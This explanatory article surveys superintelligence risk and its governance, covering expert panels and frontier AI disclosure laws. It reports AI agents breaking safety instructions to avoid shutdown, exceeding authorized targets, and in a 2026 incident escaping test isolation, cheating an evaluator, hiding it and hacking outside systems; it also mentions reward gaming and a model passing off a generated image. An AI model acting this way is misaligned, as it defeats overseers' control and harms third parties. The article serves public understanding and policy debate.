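# Governance and planning proposals for superintelligence risk

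## What superintelligence risk is and why people plan for it in advance

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Superintelligence risk is the chance that such a system, or the competition to build one, causes harm on a very large scale. People might lose control of the system, criminals or states might use it for attacks, or its owners might gain power that nobody else could check. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed laws, pledges, treaties and inspection schemes to reduce the risk before the technology arrives.

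Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable humans. Writers differ on the level required. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set it at that of the most competent humans, and suggest that superintelligence might then be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Laws identify them by the developer's revenue, by compute or by both. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, often measured in total arithmetic operations. Alignment is getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

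Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then build even better ones. It is the usual reason for thinking that superintelligence could follow AGI quickly. Many copies of an AI that matched the best AI researchers could run at once, and they would first build a better AI researcher. If each round took less time than the one before, progress would keep accelerating, which people call an "intelligence explosion".

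### Three dangers

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) trace this risk to training. Developers reward certain outputs, but the reward only approximates what they want, so a system can learn to earn the reward without doing what they intended. Training examples also never cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in a new setting. Money, access and freedom from interruption make almost any aim easier to reach, so a capable system could seek them whatever its aim. If it were also good enough at hacking and persuasion, it could copy itself across servers as computer worms do, and people would find it hard to intervene.

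Humans could also lose control without any AI plotting to take it. Once AI works faster and costs less than staff, a company or army that keeps human checks falls behind a rival that drops them.

Small versions of the problem already appear in tests. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. So a developer can remove a fault that it knows how to test for. Bengio and colleagues worry more about faults that nobody tests for and systems that behave differently when evaluated.

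A model can be misused even when it works as intended, because one that obeys its users perfectly will obey a malicious one. Few people have had the expertise to design a pathogen or break into a power grid, and a model that supplies it removes that barrier for anyone with access. Defenders get the same tools, so the danger depends largely on whether they or attackers gain more. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey expect attackers to gain, for instance through new biological weapons. Others fear that AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines, though the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could keep submarines hidden even from a superintelligence. AI companies already treat misuse as a problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model that the company offers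 to everyone as Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and to organizations that apply for access as Mythos.

The third danger is concentration of power. Rulers and company owners have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Whoever owns AI that does those jobs depends on these people much less. A fast intelligence explosion would make this worse, because a lead of a few months could become a very large one. Some writers think the first state or company to reach superintelligence could take over the world, while others expect espionage to wipe out any lead. Control of compute, the main input to AI, is already concentrated. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the compute coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

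The belief that the winner of an AI race takes everything could itself do damage. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China could end with one country overtaking the other, a war started out of fear that the balance of power is shifting, or AI that neither country controls because both cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

### The case for acting early

Regulators write most safety rules after something goes wrong, such as a crash or a bad drug. This works because society survives the accident and can try again, but it might not get another try after losing control of a superintelligent AI. Bengio and colleagues argue for preparing early because preparing too soon wastes some money and effort, while the harm from preparing too late could be permanent. They add that the world took decades to confront climate change and may not have decades for AI. Institutions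 also take time to build. An agency that can judge a frontier model needs legal powers, a budget and technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire.

Another argument for planning early comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to control, but people don't yet know enough about its effects to decide how to control it. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and it is hard to change. The dilemma is a reason to act early, but it also means that early rules rest on guesses and may be wrong.

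One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California in January 2017, requires planning for AI risks, especially catastrophic ones, to be "commensurate with their expected impact". For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about this principle. Most accepted the idea, but several disliked the wording. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, thought "commensurate" obscured the difficulty. Expected impact is probability multiplied by damage, and Lin imagined a catastrophe for everyone on Earth with a probability of 0.000001%. With eight billion people, that is a modest 80 expected deaths. But if the damage includes all the future generations who would never live, the same tiny probability can outweigh every other concern.

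Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that effort should depend on how much good it would do, since there may be little useful work to do on some large risks. Dan Weld, a computer scientist, endorsed the principle but feared that it would draw attention away from more immediate problems. He cited Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of trading software far less intelligent than the best AI of the day.

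In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and 24 co-authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, called for "proactive, adaptive governance". To reduce the need to act on guesses, they proposed rules that would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. They wanted governments to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and on-site access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers would bear the burden of proof through safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would need to be ready to license development or halt it. The paper also asked large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical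 use. At the time, an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety.

Automatic triggers depend on good measurement, which the plan acknowledges is a weakness. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, so any threshold needs a wide safety margin. Other writers put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harms that aren't prevented.

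### How fast AI moves and how fast law moves

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a best score of 15.8% by mid-2026, and Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

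The best AI agent went from completing one project in 40 to completing two in five in thirteen months. A law commonly takes a year or more to get from a bill to its first binding duties, so a law drafted at the start of that period could take effect only at the end of it.

Part of the rise comes from changes in how the models were tested. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticized each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Completing commissioned projects is also a lower bar than doing a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

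The index also shows how hard it has become to measure what AI models can do. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human judges on older models, but its scores for two newer models were two to three times too high. In one case, GPT-5.5 presented a generated picture as if it were a view of its 3D model, and a judge could only detect this by opening the file and inspecting the shape. A regulator whose rules depend on capability thresholds would have to do the same kind of checking for every new model.

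### Whether and when superintelligence arrives

Experts disagree widely about when superintelligence might arrive, and many now expect it sooner than they once did. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a much sharper shift. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

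The reason was progress in mathematics, where AI had gone from unreliable addition to solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, all in about three years. AI is strongest where results are easy to check, and Patel argues that AI research is such a field because a laboratory can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. Critics replied that most of the work in such research is choosing the right thing to measure. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text that was not in its training data.

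There is direct but patchy evidence that AI speeds up AI research. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and dropping to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence from METR's published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

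A doubling of pace could lead to an intelligence explosion only if the gains compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if they do, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Suppose that compute stays fixed and AI does all the research, so that better software means more research from the same chips. Progress then keeps accelerating if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, because each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If it yields less than one, the doublings take progressively longer and progress slows.

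In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), two researchers disagreed about how likely a software explosion is. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave it a 10–20% chance over three years, and his median date for the full automation of work was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

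*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that a runaway requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that defenders of the hypothesis have given too little support for that assumption. Rendall and colleagues list the paper among what may be the strongest replies to their own premise. Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a single slow input, such as experiments or chip production, can hold back everything else, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That weakens the objection about slow inputs for that year, but it doesn't settle whether ideas will get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

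The gap between the camps matters less for planning than it may seem. Erdil's odds still leave at least a one-in-ten chance of an explosion within three years, which is less time than a new agency or treaty usually needs. Misuse and concentration of power could happen without an explosion. The dates do affect which measures are worth their drawbacks. A pause is far more attractive to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 than to someone who expects it in 2040.

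*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, groups the proposals into categories that include pauses, licensing, safety practices in laboratories, controls on inputs such as chips, and new national or international institutions. Several now exist as law, company practice or detailed drafts. Scientific panels assess the evidence for governments, and laws require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Outside inspectors work at AI companies. A White House accord has raised the question of who is liable for harm, and lawmakers have proposed powers to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has tried a waiting period and delayed a training run. More distant ideas include a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, plans for a multinational project or open shareholding, a scenario that tests a policy by narrating its adoption, and preparations for an AI emergency.

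## The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel

Governments that want to act early on AI need an agreed account of the risks, and two international efforts now try to provide one. The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific reviews led by Turing Award-winning computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a standing United Nations (UN) body that Bengio co-chairs. Both draw on people from outside computer science, and neither recommends policy.

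### Who writes the reports

The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) involved 75 experts. The newest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026 and involved more than 100. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated one person. They give only technical feedback, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). The writers have full discretion over the text, so no government can veto a finding.

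The UN panel has a more political origin. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 by adopting the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. UN agencies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, and he recommended 40 of them for three-year terms. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states recorded no vote. The United States, the main opponent, has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

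The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States, and all serve in a personal capacity. Most are AI specialists, but the panel also covers policy, ethics and social impact. Maria Ressa, the other chair, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), rests on "broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point. The UN doesn't review or approve the findings, whereas governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line.

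The General Assembly requires the panel's work to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and limits it to non-military AI. The second limit excludes autonomous weapons and the military side of biological and chemical risks. The ban on prescription still leaves room for views on policy. In its July report, the panel asserts that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and calls a permanent UN forum for AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

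Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they share a chair and the panel cites the Safety Report on several central points. One of these points is the "evidence dilemma", essentially the Collingridge dilemma applied to AI, in which good evidence may come too late to act on. The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

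### What they found on loss of control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Some experts thought a future loss of control was implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention.

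The UN panel's July report was blunter, finding no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, would follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

A more serious case occurred outside the laboratory between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

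The panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about this incident on 21 September. Bengio said in the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel concluded that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, but it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

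The panel offered two interpretations of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem that better isolation would fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to conceal what they do. In that case, better isolation would work only until agents learned to plan around it.

Critics think the panel leans too far towards the second reading. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and sidelined corporate liability, a remedy with a long record. Salvaggio (2026) had already made a similar complaint in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* about the July report, whose definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train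 it. The criticism is only partly fair. The panel did name neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and in its July report it asks for liability rules that take account of who controls an agent. But the panel may not prescribe policy, so it cannot tell governments who should pay for a breach.

### What each field contributes

Safety engineers contribute the safety case. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require safety cases, in which operators of offshore installations show the regulator why each installation is safe. An AI developer could write one for a test environment. It would claim that an agent inside cannot reach the internet, list the barriers, and give evidence that each one holds even if the agent tries to get through. The regulator would then look for weak points like the one OpenAI's agents found. Qinghua Lu, a member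 of the UN panel who works on AI engineering, wants this kind of assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it.

Lawyers ask who owed a duty to whom and what the injured party can recover. In the same incident, they would ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain its agents and whether Hugging Face could recover its losses. Answering these questions depends on tracing the harm to a responsible person or company. The UN panel warns that this gets harder when agents act without an identifiable human supervising them.

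Economists explain why a company might skip precautions that it would like everyone to take. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $10 billion, and each can delay its product for six months of safety tests. If both test, or neither does, they split the market equally. If only one tests, it gets $2 billion and its rival gets $8 billion. A company that skips the tests therefore earns $8 billion instead of $5 billion if its rival tests, and $5 billion instead of $2 billion if its rival doesn't. So both skip them, and each earns the same $5 billion as if both had tested, but the public gets less safe products. If a rule required both companies to test, neither would lose market share by doing so, which is why the panel thinks that shared international standards could prevent a "race to the bottom".

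States have the same problem, but no court can force them to keep a promise. Specialists in international relations therefore study verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. An AI model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, so inspectors under an AI treaty would need to monitor something else, such as the chips.

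Forecasters supply probabilities that others can check. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. Careful forecasting can also show what people disagree about. The UN panel cites a survey that asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and expert forecasters about American productivity. The economists' median forecast was 1.2% annual growth by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement remained even when respondents assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed mainly over how the economy would absorb AI, so more research on AI capabilities would do little to resolve the disagreement.

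### Whether combining fields improves decisions

Mixing disciplines seems useful, but its benefits are hard to prove. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company pledges, and found little evidence of how well any of them works. The panel's own effect on decisions is just as uncertain.

Supporters of the UN's AI panel cite older scientific panels as precedents. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that climate and biodiversity panels have prompted collective action when they balanced scientific credibility with political legitimacy. The climate record only partly supports this. The IPCC's reports gave governments a common basis for negotiation, but global emissions kept rising for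 most of the three decades that followed.

A 2022 forecasting tournament tested more directly whether different kinds of expert could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people exchange arguments in mixed teams for months. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. At the end, the median AI specialist still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody can yet score those forecasts, but both groups did badly on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and AI did it in July 2025.

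The tournament suggests that bringing experts from different disciplines together exposes their disagreements more reliably than it resolves them. This is still useful to a government, which can see when other professions do not share one profession's confident estimate. The tournament also suggests that mild wording in a consensus text may hide a split between professions.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked experts how the world should govern AGI, a question the two official bodies leave to governments. It first put 22 questions to 55 AI experts and leaders, then turned their answers into 40 possible requirements for developers, governments, the UN and users, and five models of global governance. More than 200 people from 65 countries rated these in a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants see the group's ratings and reasons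 as they come in and can revise their own. The project favours national licences for AGI developers under international oversight.

In 2025 the project's head, Jerome Glenn, chaired an expert panel that urged the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. The panel also proposed a global observatory, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of a possible UN agency. Bengio was a member, so he has advised governments both with and without the ban on recommending policy. The consultation is good evidence of what its participants wanted but weak evidence of what would work, since people who answer a survey on global governance probably favour it more than most.

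The two official bodies have gained governments' attention. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a February discussion of the Safety Report that included Bengio and Singaporean minister Josephine Teo. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given two days after the UN panel published its brief, Bengio told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. But no law or government order traces clearly to either body. Even if a law closely followed the brief, it would be hard to credit to the panel, because the panel drew on company disclosures that governments could read for themselves.

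### Slow consensus and quick updates

Dozens of experts need time to agree, and AI keeps changing while they do. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

Both bodies therefore publish between editions. The Safety Report had issued two "key updates" by November 2025, the second on technical safeguards and risk management. The UN panel can issue a thematic brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, and its chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*. The brief on the OpenAI incident appeared about two months after the events ended. At the same rate of progress, task length grows by roughly 20–40% in two months, so the brief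 was much more current than a year-old report would be.

The panel could move that fast partly because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed what happened, METR had investigated independently, and the panel released its own text unedited. It would have much less to work with if a company kept an incident quiet. The panel itself complains that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

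A quick update also doesn't make governments meet sooner. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN forum where states and other interested groups discuss the panel's findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the panel's first report came out. The panel's *Preliminary Report* page lists the next meeting for May 2027 in New York, eight months after the brief on the OpenAI incident.

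## Laws that make developers publish safety plans and report incidents

The scientific panels work largely from what AI companies choose to reveal. Three American states and the European Union (EU) now require some disclosures by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the state laws, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow its pattern. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

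Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before release. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then introduced a bill focused on transparency, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

### What each law requires

SB 53's main requirement is that "large frontier developers" publish a safety framework, which explains what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The California Department of Technology defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations. Developers that meet the compute threshold but not the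 revenue threshold have a lighter duty, which is to publish a short report with each new frontier model.

The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply with the law by publishing a weak framework. But violating a published framework is illegal, and the attorney general can seek penalties, which the law firm Steptoe reports are capped at $1 million per violation. The company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

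Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement with the state, renew it every two years and pay for the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office may consider extra reporting or publication duties, so New York could tighten its law without another vote. The office may also accept federal rules on incident reports in place of its own, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

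The first New York bill also required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement. Illinois included one in SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The auditors check each year whether a company has kept its own safety commitments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the framework duty start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

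The EU's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. Signatories give their full safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to manage the risk. EU officials may therefore see more of a company's safety plans than Californian officials do, even though the company may publish less.

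| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Same two tests | Large frontier developers, on a similar model | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework, from 2028 | Summary of training data; summary of safety framework where needed |
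| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | AI Office |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | New office and attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties | Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
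| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on safety risks | State labor law bans retaliation | Bans retaliation; requires confidential channels | EU whistleblower directive; Commission reporting tool |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

The fines differ far more than they appear to in the table. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns in about 13 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $1.2 billion. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the EU can also fine a company just for refusing an information request, wherever the company has its headquarters.

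Whistleblowers matter because regulators have few other ways to learn that a developer is ignoring its framework. California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed the coverage, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. By the National Law Review's account, New York's version is wider and bans retaliation against employees who report serious risks to the company or the attorney general.

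### One incident under four laws

Suppose that on the morning of Monday 6 March 2028, engineers at a large AI company discover that one of its agents left a cybersecurity test over the weekend. It used a leaked password to enter a web-hosting firm's servers and copied customer files. Nobody was hurt, and repairs will cost about $3 million. The company earns well over $500 million a year, sells its models in Europe and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the one behind this agent.

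In California, the company's lawyers would check whether this was a "critical safety incident". The law recognizes four kinds:

- access to or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- deception by the model to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

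Only the deception clause could apply. If the agent left through a network gap left open by mistake, the company would not have to report it to California. If the agent also falsified logs to hide its actions, the company would probably have until 21 March to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The report would stay confidential because the California Legislature exempted such reports from the state's public records law. The office publishes only anonymized totals once a year, so Californians might learn in 2029 that a developer had reported one incident.

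The reporting deadline in New York and Illinois would be Thursday morning. Both states' laws draw heavily on California's, so the company might argue there too that nothing reportable had happened. The outcome in New York is harder to predict. According to the National Law Review, developers there must report a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, which would cover the escape more easily, but the March 2026 amendment brought key definitions closer to California's. In Illinois, an auditor could catch the problem even if the company didn't report it. If the company had promised in its framework to cut test environments off from the internet, the auditor should find that it broke the promise, though perhaps months later.

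The EU's code of practice fits this case best. It gives the company five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office should hear by Saturday. The AI Act doesn't require the AI Office or the company to tell the public. If the files include Europeans' personal data, EU privacy law gives the hosting firm 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, and the firm must also warn the people affected if the risk to them is high. The first outsiders to hear could easily be the hosting firm's customers, notified by the firm that was breached.

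### What disclosure has shown so far

Developers have published the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Anthropic, for example, published its framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No public penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows SB 53's main use, which is to let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its published promises, but it also shows the weakness of letting companies write those promises.

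SB 53 faced a more serious test in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reported that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack, and Wiener called that omission a mistake. The public learned of the hacks anyway, because the companies announced them. In November the state released its next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight", according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, is therefore moving part of the way back towards it.

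The EU has used its powers more actively. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to 黃 (2026), in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*, each company then received two sets of questions, and the last answers arrived on 24 November. The second set covered how many incidents there had been, how many affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. A Commission spokesman confirmed the exchange but refused to give the number of incidents.

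The European Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It has not found either company in breach of the act or fined them.

Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission could not yet fine anyone at that time, but the episode shows the risk of relying on companies to report on themselves, since a regulator cannot ask for a report it doesn't know is missing.

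### Whether research is exempt

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so any EU case will have to overcome this exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption plainly covers what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Legislators meant to keep regulators out of the laboratory, and both hacks began in internal tests.

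The Commission has given more than one answer. It told Soares that providers' duties apply across a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. The act partly supports this, since it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. An unnamed Commission official made a narrower argument to Euronews, which 黃 also reports. The official said the Commission would not police tests, but that the act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as it did here because Hugging Face has European customers.

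Bloomberg's sources suggest a third approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. This looks safer for the Commission than claiming authority over the tests, because both companies already sell models in Europe and so have a duty to assess risk. A court would still have to accept that the duty covers models not yet on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale, and that experts have no clear consensus on models still in testing.

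The answer matters for superintelligence because a company that used AI to build better AI could keep its best models to itself for months, and those would be the models most likely to escape human control. If the exemption covers them, the AI Office would have no authority over them until the company chose to sell one. California's law does better, at least on paper, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

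### The compute threshold

All of these duties depend on a law's definition of a covered model, and the American definitions start with compute. This was a sensible starting point because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer examination, and warned that regulators would need to update the thresholds and add other measures.

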